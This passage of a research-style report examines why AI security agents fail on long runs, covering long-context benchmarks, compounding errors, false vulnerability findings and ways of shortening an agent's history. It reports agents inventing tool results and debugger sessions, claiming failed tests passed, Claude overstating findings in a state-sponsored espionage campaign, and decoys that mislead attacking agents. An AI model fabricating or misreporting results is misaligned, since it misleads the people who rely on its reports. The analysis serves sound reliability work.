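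In late 2025, accuracy on this test still fell steeply as the context lengthened. Gemini 3 Pro scored 77% at 128,000 tokens and 26.3% at a million, according to Google's own figures, cited by R&D World. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 brings one million token context window* gives scores at a million tokens of 18.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 76% for Claude Opus 4.6. A comparison by allthings.how, which draws on Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7, has a slightly higher figure for Opus 4.6. The scores for the two newest models below come from OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

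| Model | Shorter contexts | Longer contexts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% (128,000 tokens) | 26.3% (1 million) | R&D World |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9% (256,000) | 78.3% (1 million) | allthings.how |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.2% (256,000) | 32.2% (1 million) | allthings.how |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% (256,000–512,000) | 73.8% (512,000–1 million) | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% (256,000–512,000) | 96.3% (512,000–1 million) | OpenAI |

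On this kind of retrieval, accuracy now starts to fall at longer contexts, and it falls much less. GPT-5.6 Sol still lost about 18 points between the two ranges, while GPT-6 Astra lost fewer than four. Willison, an independent commentator, wrote that OpenAI may have overcome a long-standing problem with long contexts. OpenAI has already released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*.

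These scores call for some caution because the companies report them about their own models. OpenAI gives the best score across all levels of reasoning effort, and that score may require more effort than a developer would pay for at every step of a long run. R&D World says Google has moved to a harder version of the test, so older scores are hard to compare with newer ones.

Long-context accuracy has also not improved steadily between model versions. Claude Opus 4.7 fixed more software problems than Opus 4.6 on the SWE-bench Verified coding benchmark (87.6% against 80.8%), but its MRCR score at a million tokens was less than half of Opus 4.6's. A security team that upgraded its agent because of the coding score could have made it worse at finding earlier evidence.

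MRCR also tests only part of what a security agent does. The question specifies exactly which passage to find, and the model answers once. It doesn't have to decide whether it has read enough, keep to a rule from the start of the run, or combine facts from several files. Models failed in these ways on LOCA-bench, and a model with a near-perfect MRCR score may still do so. Running GPT-6 Astra on LOCA-bench at 128,000 and 256,000 tokens would be a more direct test.

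Second-hand figures for a slightly older model suggest that following connections is harder than finding a passage. CodingFleet, a vendor's blog, lists GPT-5.5 at 74.0% on MRCR with a million tokens but only 45.4% on a Graphwalks test, where the model must trace links through a large network. Tracing links is closer than finding a passage to following a value from function to function through a program. Chroma points out that a longer Graphwalks input contains a larger network and is therefore a harder problem, so some of the gap may have nothing to do with context rot.

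## How errors accumulate over many steps

Long runs may also fail because they contain many steps that depend on each other, and any step can go wrong. LOCA-bench could not separate this cause from context rot. A security team should filter what its tools return if the length of the text causes the failures, but check intermediate results before the agent builds on them if the number of steps does.

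### The arithmetic of dependent steps

Per-step reliability, r, is the probability that an agent carries out one step correctly. Suppose a task needs H steps, each step succeeds independently with the same probability, and a single error ruins the task. Then:

- Probability of success = r^H

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task 37% of the time, and one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time completes it 90% of the time. Few people would care about the difference between 99% and 99.9% on a test of single steps.

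Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find the longest task an agent completes with probability s. The answer is ln(s) ÷ ln(r) steps, where r is the success rate per step. For a 50% chance of success, that is 69 steps at r = 0.99 and 693 at r = 0.999. When r is close to 1, halving the error rate roughly doubles the task length. They offer this as an illustration, and their own experiments contradict its assumptions.

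H is the number of dependent steps, which is usually smaller than the number of tool calls. An agent that runs 20 searches and finds the right file on the last one has wasted tokens, but the failed searches don't affect its conclusion. If the same agent follows an input through ten functions and misreads one, its conclusion may be wrong even if it read the other nine correctly. A run of 200 tool calls might therefore contain only 10 or 20 dependent steps, and a developer who puts 200 into the formula will greatly underestimate the agent's reliability.

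### Whether the risk stays constant

The best-known test of the constant-risk assumption uses time instead of steps. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, compared agents' success rates with the time people need for the same tasks, using data from METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant risk of failure for each minute a person would need to do the task. An agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would then complete a quarter of two-hour tasks.

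Under this model, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be about a third of the length at which it succeeds half the time. Kwa and colleagues found it was only a quarter to a sixth of that length. In a February 2026 blog post, Ord withdrew the hypothesis and concluded that an agent's risk of failure falls as a task goes on.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that success rates at different task lengths cannot establish that an agent's risk of failure per step falls during a task, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of failing at each step of an easy task and a 10% chance at each step of a hard one, and half of all tasks are hard. Its average success rate is 63% for 10 steps, 47% for 20, 39% for 30 and 34% for 40. The decline slows, so the risk per step appears to fall, although it is constant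 within every task. This happens because the agent fails almost all the hard tasks by step 40, so nearly all its remaining successes are on easy ones.

Running each task more than once can reveal how much the tasks differ in difficulty. An agent that succeeds half the time at some length will succeed twice in a row on a quarter of the tasks if they are all equally hard, but on half of them if it always solves half and never solves the rest. The more the tasks differ, the more misleading the average curve is, and the steeper the decline within each task must be.

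Zhao applied this idea to two public sets of METR's results and found no model whose risk clearly fell within a task. For the five strongest models in the older set, the risk seemed to rise. In the newer set, that result disappeared when the analysis used only tasks that people had been timed on. The method also assumes that a two-hour task behaves like a one-hour task followed by more of the same. METR's data can't be used to test that assumption, because each task exists at only one length.

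### Errors that agents repair

The formula r^H also treats every error as fatal, but many are not. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,259 records of agents using websites and desktop programs and found 1,403 errors. The agents recovered from 725 of them (52%) without help, often within a few steps. In 172 of those recoveries, the record contained no sign that the agent had noticed its mistake. For instance, an agent might switch back and forth between two product pages and then choose the right product.

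Agents on desktop tasks recovered from 55% of their errors, while the agent on website tasks recovered from 33%. Part of that gap may be because the website runs had no screenshots, which left annotators with less evidence of recovery.

If an agent repairs a share c of its errors before they do harm, the failure rate per step drops from 1 − r to (1 − r)(1 − c). At r = 0.99, repairing half of all errors raises the chance of success on a 100-step task from 37% to 61%. The chance of success still falls with every additional step, but the agent can take about twice as many steps before it drops to 50%.

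Security agents may repair fewer of their errors than this, at least when they only read code or logs. An agent that types into the wrong field on a website can see the mistake in the next screenshot. But if it wrongly concludes that a function checks its input and moves on to another function, the next tool result may look normal. Running the code, where possible, can expose such a mistake. When Kwa and colleagues read transcripts of agent runs, newer models seemed much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating them, but agents still struggled when feedback was unclear or when they had to look for relevant information themselves.

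Some errors also cannot be undone, such as when an agent attacks a system outside the agreed scope of a penetration test.

Duan and colleagues report that recovering from one error can help an agent recover from later errors of the same type. This may be learning within the run, but the same pattern would appear if some agents were better than others at handling that type of error.

### Errors that lead to more errors

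Sinha and colleagues tested whether a model makes more mistakes after seeing its own mistakes. They gave models a list of words, each with a number, then named one word per turn for the model to look up and add to a running total. The task required no planning or knowledge beyond the prompt, and all but the smallest models almost always got the first turn right. Even so, the best model in the test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

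Accuracy on each turn also fell as the task went on. The scoring counted an answer as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. The fall therefore came from new mistakes, not from old ones carried forward.

To find the cause, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with a mixture of right and wrong ones and measured accuracy at turn 100. They varied only the share of errors, keeping the number of turns and the format the same. Even with an error-free history, many models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, which is evidence that length itself reduces accuracy. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 with an error-free history, but they also got worse as the errors increased. The researchers call this effect of earlier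 errors self-conditioning. They attribute it to models being trained to continue text in the most likely way, since the likely continuation of a history full of mistakes is another mistake.

Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of wrong answers as after a history of correct ones. Asking non-reasoning models to think step by step did not have the same benefit. Asking models to recheck their earlier totals had mixed results, because the checks used up the context window and sometimes contained arithmetic errors.

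Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained reasoning models to complete tasks correctly instead of continuing a pattern. It may also have helped that the scaffold removed the models' reasoning from earlier turns, and that they did not refer back to their earlier answers. Many security agents meet neither condition. Codex and newer Claude models keep earlier reasoning in the context, and an agent tracing a flaw has to rely on its earlier conclusions. The result for reasoning models is encouraging, but it comes from an addition task and may not apply to a long code analysis.

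Reasoning also let models complete many more additions in one reply. DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four, while DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning version, managed more than 100. With a required accuracy of 80%, GPT-5 reached 2,176 additions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120. If the per-step reliability r were constant, it would be about 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.81% for these three models, respectively.

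There is weaker evidence of self-conditioning in more realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues examined annotated agent failures on three benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% of them, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. They admit that such judgements are subjective, and a failure that keeps getting worse can have other causes. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that small models repeat tool calls they have just seen fail. Albayaydh and colleagues also cite a study in which programming agents reread files and repeated failed calls as their conversations grew longer.

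One possible remedy is to delete mistakes from the agent's history, but this doesn't undo any changes they made to the files or systems the agent is working on. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in tasks where an agent fills in a grid, such as a weekly plan. They stopped runs at 319 points where the agent had saved a wrong value, edited the history but left the wrong value in place, and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue.

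One version of the history included a note that described the mistake and gave the correct value. The new agent got 66% of the next entries right, compared with 51% after a note of the same length with no useful information. Another version was edited to look as if the agent had saved the correct value from the start. The new agent then got 44% right, compared with 50% for the unedited history. Both versions contained the correct value, so the drop can't come from missing information. The new agent may have treated the entry as finished and left it alone.

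Here a visible error was less harmful than a false record of success. This is consistent with the addition experiment, where the wrong answers had no effect outside the text and nobody pointed them out. The result suggests that a scaffold should label mistakes instead of hiding them. Developers will not always be able to provide a correction as good as the researchers' note, because someone must first find the error and know the correct value.

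### Mittal's case against context length

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) makes the most direct claim that long runs fail because of the number of steps rather than the length of the context. The study covers 10,664 runs, in which nine models were tested on four kinds of synthetic task. In three of the tasks, the model receives a series of operations, such as changes to account balances or edits to a short string, and reports the result. In the fourth, it uses a tool to follow a hidden chain in which each point reveals only the next one.

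The hidden chain can be used to check the formula. If r is constant, the success rate at 16 steps should equal the square of the success rate at 8 steps.

| Model | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps | Prediction for 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 87% | 13% | 76% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 93% | 67% | 0% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 67% | 27% | 45% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 20% | 7% | 4% |
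| Qwen2.5-7B | 7% | 13% | 33% | 2% |

The three largest models did worse at 16 steps than a constant r predicts, two of them by a wide margin. The smallest model in the table improved as the chain got longer, which the formula doesn't allow. Small differences mean little, because all the scores are multiples of one fifteenth and so each probably comes from only 15 runs. Across all the tasks, the formula fitted better than the alternatives for 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. Mittal nevertheless concludes that the risk rises during a run, because average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third.

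That fall is hard to interpret because Mittal does not explain how the study scored steps that came after an error. If a model with r = 0.95 keeps a running total and never corrects a mistake, 60% of its totals will be right at step 10 and 21% at step 30. Its measured accuracy would fall steeply even though it adds equally well at every step. Sinha and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring each answer against the model's own previous total.

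The case against context length rests on presenting the same operations in three ways:

- Natural: one operation per turn, with the full history.
- Compressed: one operation per turn, with a shortened history and a carried-over summary of the current state.
- Padded: all the operations in a single turn.

Mittal found that the log-odds of success fell by 0.44 each time the number of operations doubled in the natural condition, and by 0.69 in the compressed condition, which shortened the context. At these rates, a model that succeeds 80% of the time with 2 operations would succeed with 32 about 41% of the time in the natural condition and about 20% in the compressed one. Because the decline was steeper with a shorter context, Mittal concludes that context length did not cause it.

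This would follow if the compressed condition had changed only the context's length, but it also removed the model's own earlier work. Mittal acknowledges this when discussing earlier research, where losing that work is a different kind of failure from not finding a fact in a long document. The shorter context may have helped the models, but the missing information may have hurt them more. The measured slope combines the two effects, so it cannot rule out either.

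Sinha and colleagues got the opposite result when they shortened the history. A model that saw only its most recent turns kept going for longer. The shorter history left out most of the model's old mistakes but nothing it needed, because the task requires only the latest total. Whether shortening helps therefore depends on what the scaffold removes. Neither result shows how much harm a long history does by itself.

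Despite its name, the padded condition only puts all the operations in one message and adds no irrelevant text, so it does not fill this gap. Its slope of −0.40 did not differ significantly from the natural condition's (p = 0.51), which suggests that splitting the work into turns was not the main problem. The contexts were probably short, since the longest of these tasks had 32 brief operations. Even if an experiment with a few thousand tokens found no harm from length, it could be weak evidence about an agent with 100,000 tokens of history.

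The models tested are another limitation. The three commercial ones, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, are small, inexpensive models from past generations. The largest open model is DeepSeek-V3, which did much worse than its reasoning version on Sinha and colleagues' additions. Mittal's claim that every model "collapses" within 16 steps may not be true of the models security teams use now.

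Mittal also projects how often agents would succeed on longer tasks, supposedly from an average per-step reliability of 0.61. The projections do not follow from that number:

| Steps | Mittal's projection | 0.61^H | Average of two unequal groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| 15 | 0.36 | below 0.001 | 0.37 |
| 20 | 0.33 | below 0.001 | 0.36 |
| 30 | 0.30 | below 0.001 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 0.24 | below 0.001 | 0.24 |

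Mittal does not state how the projections were computed. The study most likely applied the formula to each combination of model and task and averaged the results. The last column shows the result of this method for an invented example in which 40% of the combinations have r = 0.995 and 60% have r = 0.353. Their average r is also 0.61, but the average success rate falls slowly because the combinations with the higher r keep succeeding long after the others have failed. Zhao describes the same effect for METR's tasks.

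If that is how the figures arose, the figure of 0.24 at 100 steps does not describe any one agent. In the example, some agents complete 100 steps about 61% of the time and the rest never do. A developer would have to measure r for one model on one kind of task before using the formula.

### Separating length from steps

Two other studies support Mittal's view that steps matter, and they control better for length. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) had models process many short items in one prompt. Adding irrelevant filler to each item raised the average item length from 136 to 326 tokens, but the success rate hardly changed when the number of items was held constant. The test varied length separately from the number of items, but only over a small range.

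*ProgramDistill* (2026) uses programming tasks that require a series of dependent repairs, which is closer to security work. Scores fell as the number of repairs rose, even among runs with similar context lengths. Most of the context growth occurred by the fourth repair, but scores kept falling after that. The study compared existing runs and did not control context length, so tasks with more repairs may also have been harder in other ways.

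There is equally good evidence that longer input reduces reliability even without extra steps. Heelan's test on the Linux kernel used a single call to the model, and the known flaw was still harder to find in the larger excerpt. Both input length and the number of steps therefore matter, but it is not yet clear how much each contributes in a long security analysis.

An experiment could measure this by varying the amount of irrelevant text and the number of dependent steps independently. The researchers would write test programs in which outside input passes through a chain of functions to a sensitive operation. Half the programs would check the input somewhere along the chain. As in Mittal's hidden chain, the agent would learn the name of each function only by reading the one before it. A run would succeed only if the agent listed the whole path and correctly decided whether the program was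 safe.

The chains would have either 8 or 64 functions. The researchers would add unrelated code to the tool results until every context reached a total of either 60,000 or 240,000 tokens. The context window would have to be large enough that the scaffold never removed anything. Some illustrative success rates show how the results would differ:

| Cause of failure | 8 steps, 60,000 tokens | 8 steps, 240,000 tokens | 64 steps, 60,000 tokens | 64 steps, 240,000 tokens |
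|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps only | 92% | 92% | 53% | 53% |
| Length only | 92% | 53% | 92% | 53% |
| Length lowers r at every step | 92% | 85% | 53% | 27% |

The last row shows the case where the extra text lowers r from 0.99 to 0.98. This seems the most plausible outcome, since a model has to find the relevant facts in its context at every step. The success rate would then fall by 7 points on the short chain and 26 on the long one, so a test on short chains would make the extra text look almost harmless.

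The kind of filler would also matter, because Chroma found that text resembling the answer does more harm than ordinary text. The researchers should therefore repeat the test with filler that contains similar function names. They should also record how much the model reasons at each step. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) does this for problems that follow a long passage of Shakespeare, to see whether irrelevant text makes models reason less. Each program needs several runs so that differences between programs do not distort the curve. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) gives another reason to repeat runs. In 23,392 runs by ten models, single-attempt success and consistent success over repeated attempts diverged as tasks got longer.

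Finally, the researchers could insert one wrong conclusion early in some runs. They could then score each later step against the agent's own previous conclusion to tell whether the error caused new mistakes or was only carried forward.

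## How false findings arise and how they are caught

An uncorrected mistake can end up in an agent's report as a finding. Different mistakes need different checks. For example, searching the code will show that a function doesn't exist, but not that the agent has misunderstood a real one.

### Five kinds of false finding

Suppose an agent reviews a network service written in C. The function read_name copies a user's name into a 64-byte space in memory, and the code that calls it has already rejected any name too long to fit. There is no flaw here, but the agent could report one in several ways:

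| Mistake | What the agent reports | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Invented tool result | "The debugger shows a crash in read_name." | The agent never ran the debugger. |
| Invented function | "The flaw is in copy_name_fast." | The program has no such function. |
| Misread result | "The service crashed during the test." | The output shows that the agent's own test script crashed. |
| Untested success | "A 200-byte name crashes the service." | The agent wrote this test but never ran it. |
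| Bad reasoning | "read_name can overflow because it doesn't check the length." | The function has no check, but it never receives a long name. |

A scaffold can catch some false findings automatically by comparing the report with the log of tool calls, searching the code for every function the report names, and flagging any claimed success that has no matching test. A misread result passes these checks because the test did take place, so a reviewer has to read the test output. Slack's reviewing agent puts findings with no evidence and findings with misread evidence in the same class, so its scores do not show how common each mistake is.

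Bad reasoning is harder to catch because every fact in the report may be true. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices. In *Don’t Insert Crazy! On cURL and AI Slop*, he describes false reports based on ordinary uses of strcpy, a standard C function that copies text without checking whether it fits. A call to strcpy is dangerous only if the text can be too long, and the code needed to check that may be in another file.

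One report can contain several of these mistakes. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) analyzes a report that described a function that did not exist, a crash that did not happen, and a made-up debugger session with the contents of the processor's registers. Such detail used to be a sign that someone had done the work, but a language model can produce it without running anything.

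Forgetting does not by itself produce a false statement, since an agent that has lost a file can open it again, using more tokens. In deliberate misreporting, an agent knows the correct result but reports a different one to complete its task, for example by saying that a failed test passed. A reviewer can't tell from the report alone whether the false statement was deliberate, because an agent that misread the result would write the same sentence.

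### From a lost file to a false record

Forgetting can still lead to a false finding if the agent fills the gap from memory. Here is a constructed example from a code review:

- Step 5: The agent reads a function that rejects records over 512 bytes, but only if they use the newer of two formats.
- Step 40: The scaffold drops the oldest tool results to make room, including this file.
- Step 55: The agent writes notes on the program's input checks. It records that the function rejects all records over 512 bytes.
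- Step 70: The agent finds code that copies a record into a 512-byte space without checking the length. It consults its notes and decides that the copy is safe.
- Step 71: The agent adds this decision to its notes.
- Step 90: The agent reports that the program handles records safely, and cites both notes.

At step 40 the agent had lost information but had not yet claimed anything false. It first made a false claim at step 55, when it described a file it could no longer see. By step 90 the two notes seemed to support each other, although the second depended entirely on the first. Truncation does not cause every false claim, since one agent in LOCA-bench changed a reading that it had looked up correctly.

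A reviewer who checks the citation will find that the file and the function both exist. The agent could discover the mistake by reopening the file, which takes a single tool call, but the note looks like a finished check, so the agent has no reason to. A note that quoted the relevant lines and recorded their source would be easier to verify and would probably have preserved the condition about formats.

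In *Managing Your Context is the Key to Successful Agents*, Breunig calls it context poisoning when an error enters the context and the model keeps referring to it. His example is an agent playing Pokémon, described in Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5. False information about the game got into the agent's goals and summary and could take a very long time to undo. Meanwhile, the agent pursued goals it could not reach.

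*More Vulnerable than You Think* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides some experimental evidence on which errors persist. The researchers recorded agents using online services, cut the runs off partway, and added one false step before letting the agent continue. Qwen2.5-72B completed about as many tasks as before (73%) when the false step used the wrong tool, but its completion rate fell from 62.7% to 49.7% when the step used the right tool with a wrong value. GPT-4o lost only about two points in either case.

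Xiong and colleagues observed that when agents gave a tool a wrong value, they often trusted the response and carried on. A wrong but valid value returns a normal answer to a different question, whereas calling the wrong tool tends to return something visibly out of place. In an alert investigation, an agent that mistyped a machine's name could receive valid logs from a different machine. The models in this experiment are old, so the sizes of the drops may not apply to current ones.

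### Evidence planted to deceive

An agent can also read everything correctly and still be wrong because someone planted false information for it to find. *‘Context Bombs’ Cut AI Attack Success by Misleading Agents With Fake Targets* (Townsend, 2026), a SecurityWeek news article, reports that such deception cut the success of AI attacks by up to 91%. The figure comes from *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) by Tracebit, which has a commercial interest in the result because it sells decoys.

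Tracebit had seven models attack a test environment on Amazon's cloud platform across 773 runs. Each agent started with few permissions and had two hours to reach any of nine objectives, such as reading protected data. The basic environment contained standard decoys, which alert defenders when an intruder touches them. Tracebit then added nine kinds of deception, first one at a time, then all together.

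One test used a fake penetration-test report that labelled the real targets as decoys. GPT-5.6 Cyber and three Chinese models (Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek) reached at least one objective in 39 of 40 runs without the report and in 2 of 40 with it. Some agents read the report accurately, believed its false warnings and stopped early. An agent on an authorised penetration test could make the same mistake and leave real weaknesses out of its own findings.

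With all nine kinds of deception in place, the average number of objectives reached per run fell by 91%, from 2.48 to 0.23. The share of runs that reached at least one objective fell somewhat less, from 70 of 71 to 13 of 70. GPT-6 Astra accounted for eight of those 13 successes, in only 10 runs. According to Tracebit, Astra reached its objectives sooner with the fake report than without it. The report may have helped it locate the targets, but the result doesn't establish that.

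Each model had about ten runs in each condition, so small differences between models mean little. Tracebit also excluded runs in which a model refused the task or a technical failure occurred. Still, the main effect is too large to be explained by chance, and earlier research is consistent with it. *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, a peer-reviewed study from 2025, reports that planted traps and similar defences protected all 11 of its capture-the-flag machines from AI agents.

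Checking citations does not protect an agent against planted evidence, because the cited document exists and contains what the agent reports. The agent has to test the document's claims against the system itself. That is easier for an authorised tester than for an intruder, who risks setting off an alarm by touching a supposed decoy.

### False findings in an espionage campaign

The best-known account of false findings in a real operation is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, and a handful of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* notes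 scepticism about that estimate.

Anthropic writes that Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally fabricated data. It reported obtaining login details that did not work and presented publicly available information as critical discoveries. The attackers therefore had to check every result. At the time, Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

These examples probably involve different mistakes. Publicly available information is real, so the model was wrong only about its importance. Login details that do not work could be invented, copied incorrectly, or out of date, and Anthropic does not explain which. Whether a login works is one of the easiest things to check, and the attackers had directed Claude to test the ones it collected. Evidently an agent can have a good test available and still make false claims about the result.

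A false claim could also have persisted between sessions of the campaign. Claude kept files listing the services and login details it had discovered, so that the attackers could resume after an interruption or hand the work to someone else. A false entry would have looked like an established fact in the next session, although Anthropic doesn't describe a case where this happened.

### Bug reports to the curl project

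The curl project has received AI-written reports from many people and tools, and its experience with them changed considerably during 2026. For years it paid rewards for reports of real vulnerabilities. Through 2025 it received more and more worthless reports, which Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, and others call AI slop. According to LWN, Stenberg asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He also banned reporters, but they could open new accounts the next day. The project ended the rewards on 1 February 2026.

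By April the worthless reports had largely stopped. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that almost every report by then involved AI and that most were very good. About 15% to 16% described a confirmed vulnerability, at least as high a share as in 2024, before the flood. A larger share than before described real bugs that had no effect on security.

Better models probably helped, but the project had also removed the financial reward and twice changed the platform it used for reports. Any of these changes could have discouraged people from submitting whatever a chatbot gave them.

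Even with a steady confirmation rate, the workload grows when more reports arrive, and they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. If 15% are confirmed, 100 reports contain 85 that are not vulnerabilities, and 200 contain 170. Rejecting each of these also takes longer than it used to, because a polished report about a real bug needs a proper investigation. Stenberg estimates in his October slides that each report takes hours to days.

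Most of the remaining errors concern what counts as a vulnerability. In May, the curl project received an analysis of its code by Mythos, a model that Anthropic had at first released only to selected organisations because of its skill at finding flaws. The analysis listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours, Stenberg and his colleagues accepted one, of low severity. They judged another to be an ordinary bug and rejected the other three as false positives because curl's documentation already described the behaviour. The model had apparently read the code correctly but had not taken account of the documented behaviour.

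Even an expert can change his mind about such cases. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026*, describes confirming a vulnerability and then withdrawing the confirmation because he decided it was just a bug. Some of the "false positives" in any count therefore depend on where the reviewer draws the line between a bug and a vulnerability.

The share of valid findings also depends on how much checking happens before the project sees them. In October 2025, Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] October 17, 2025*, reported that two AI analysers, ZeroPath and AISLE, had produced 809 possible issues, about 15% of them real problems. AISLE (2026) states in a press release that the curl team accepted 28 of its 29 findings in August 2026. This result shows that AI-assisted findings can be almost entirely correct, although AISLE chose to publicise it and Stenberg credits the company's skilled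 staff as well as its software.

According to *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, Stenberg (2026), about ten new reports a day were still arriving, and the project would start handling those of low and medium severity in public.

Neither Anthropic's account nor curl's experience can show whether agents make more false claims as they make more tool calls. Anthropic gives no count of true and false claims. The people who report bugs to curl rarely name the model they used, let alone the length of the run. To measure the effect, researchers would need the full log of each run, a true-or-false verdict on every claim, and the number of tool calls that came before each claim. They would also have to compare runs on equally difficult targets, since hard targets lead to longer runs and probably to more mistakes.

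### What running the code can settle

Running a test is the most convincing way to check many findings, but each test answers a narrow question:

| Claim | Test | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| This input crashes the program. | Run it several times on a clean copy. | The cause, the severity, and whether an attacker can reach the flaw |
| These login details work. | Try them on a system the owner has agreed to include. | Whether they give access to anything important |
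| This patch fixes the flaw. | Run the same input on the patched program. | Whether a different input still triggers the flaw |

The scaffold or the recipient has to run the test, because an agent can invent a test result. A reproducer (an input or small program that triggers the problem) is therefore much better evidence than a transcript. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) describes an email from an Anthropic scanning service that claimed 45 vulnerabilities in curl and included reproducers. The service rated 44 as low severity and one as medium, but a reproducer cannot confirm these ratings.

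If the same input crashes a program every time, and a memory-checking tool reports that the program used memory it should not have, the memory error is real. The cause may still be unclear. One function can damage memory that another function uses much later, and the program then crashes in the second function. A crash can also come from a different flaw than the tester had in mind, which may explain two of OpenCode's ten crashes in Lu and Chen's study.

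A crash also doesn't show how serious a flaw is. Root.cz's *Curl má chybu v nahrávání dat přes HTTP/2* reports on a flaw in how curl uploads data with HTTP/2, a common web protocol. After an upload, curl could keep using memory it had already released. The person who discovered the flaw used it to run their own code on the uploading computer. Doing so requires precise knowledge of how that copy of curl was built and how it arranges its memory, so curl's developers expect most real attacks to cause only a crash.

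Whether an attacker can reach a flaw is a separate question. An attacker can reach this one only if the victim uploads a file of about 135 kilobytes to a malicious server whose certificate passes the victim's checks. Those conditions are restrictive but possible. An agent may instead produce a crash by calling an internal function directly with a value that the rest of the program would never pass to it. That crash is reproducible, but no outsider could cause it.

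### When the agent reports that nothing is wrong

When an agent wrongly reports that code has no flaws, the error is harder to catch than a false alarm. Someone can check a false alarm by looking at the particular place it identifies. No single test can confirm that code has no flaws, because the claim covers every line and every possible input, and the only way to refute it is to find the flaw the agent missed. A team that has just received a clean report also has little reason to keep looking.

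The Mythos analysis of curl found no memory-safety vulnerabilities, but the code it examined almost certainly contained one, the HTTP/2 flaw. That flaw affected every version from 8.12.0 to 8.22.0, and the analysis took place between the releases of 8.20.0 and 8.21.0. The analysis covered about 178,000 lines and listed HTTP/2 among the areas examined. It also described curl's defences as systematically closing off the kinds of flaw that such a search would normally find.

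Other tools and many people had also missed the flaw, so Mythos's miss does not make it a poor tool. According to AISLE, other AI systems had stopped finding vulnerabilities in curl before AISLE made 28 valid findings in August. A tool may stop finding flaws because it has reached the limit of what it can detect, even though flaws remain in the program.

A clean result is more useful if the team knows how often the agent misses flaws. o3 found the flaw in 8% of its runs on Heelan's smaller excerpt, so a single clean run would have been almost no evidence that the flaw was absent. If runs are independent, a team would need 36 of them at that rate to bring the chance of missing the flaw every time below 5%, and about 300 at the 1% rate for the larger excerpt.

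These numbers hold only if the agent can recognise that kind of flaw. If it can't, more runs will not help. A team can test for this by putting known flaws into a copy of the program and counting how many the agent finds. The result applies only to flaws of a similar kind, but it gives the team some basis for judging the agent's next clean report.

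## What is lost when the history is shortened

A scaffold that shortens an agent's history has to remove parts of it before anyone knows what the agent will need. Lu and Chen illustrate the difficulty with a small program that receives messages. The first byte of each message selects a mode, the second gives the length of the data, and the data follows. Suppose that at call 5 an agent reads a check that rejects any message whose stated length is greater than the amount of data received. At call 80, it finds a function that copies the data into an eight-byte space. The program has a flaw, because the check ensures that there is enough data to copy but not that the data fits.

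An agent that remembers only that "the program checks the length" will probably call the copy safe and miss the flaw. An agent that has forgotten the check may suspect the flaw but test it with a message that contains less data than its stated length. The program would reject that message before the copy, and the agent might take the lack of a crash as evidence that the code is safe.

### Five ways to shorten a history

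| Method | What the scaffold does | What survives of the check | Main cost | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Drops the oldest text | Nothing | Repeated reading | The agent doesn't know that the check exists. |
| Clearing tool results | Deletes old output but keeps the agent's own messages | Any remark the agent made about it | Repeated reading | The agent treats its remark as the full condition. |
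| Compaction | Replaces the history with a model's summary | Whatever the summary includes | A model call that reads the whole history | The summary omits or changes the condition. |
| Handover | Starts a fresh agent with a written report | Whatever the report includes | Writing the report, and time for the new agent to find its bearings | The new agent trusts its predecessor's mistakes. |
| External storage | Saves evidence outside the context | The original text, if the agent saved it | Saving and looking up | The agent never looks it up, or the record is out of date. |

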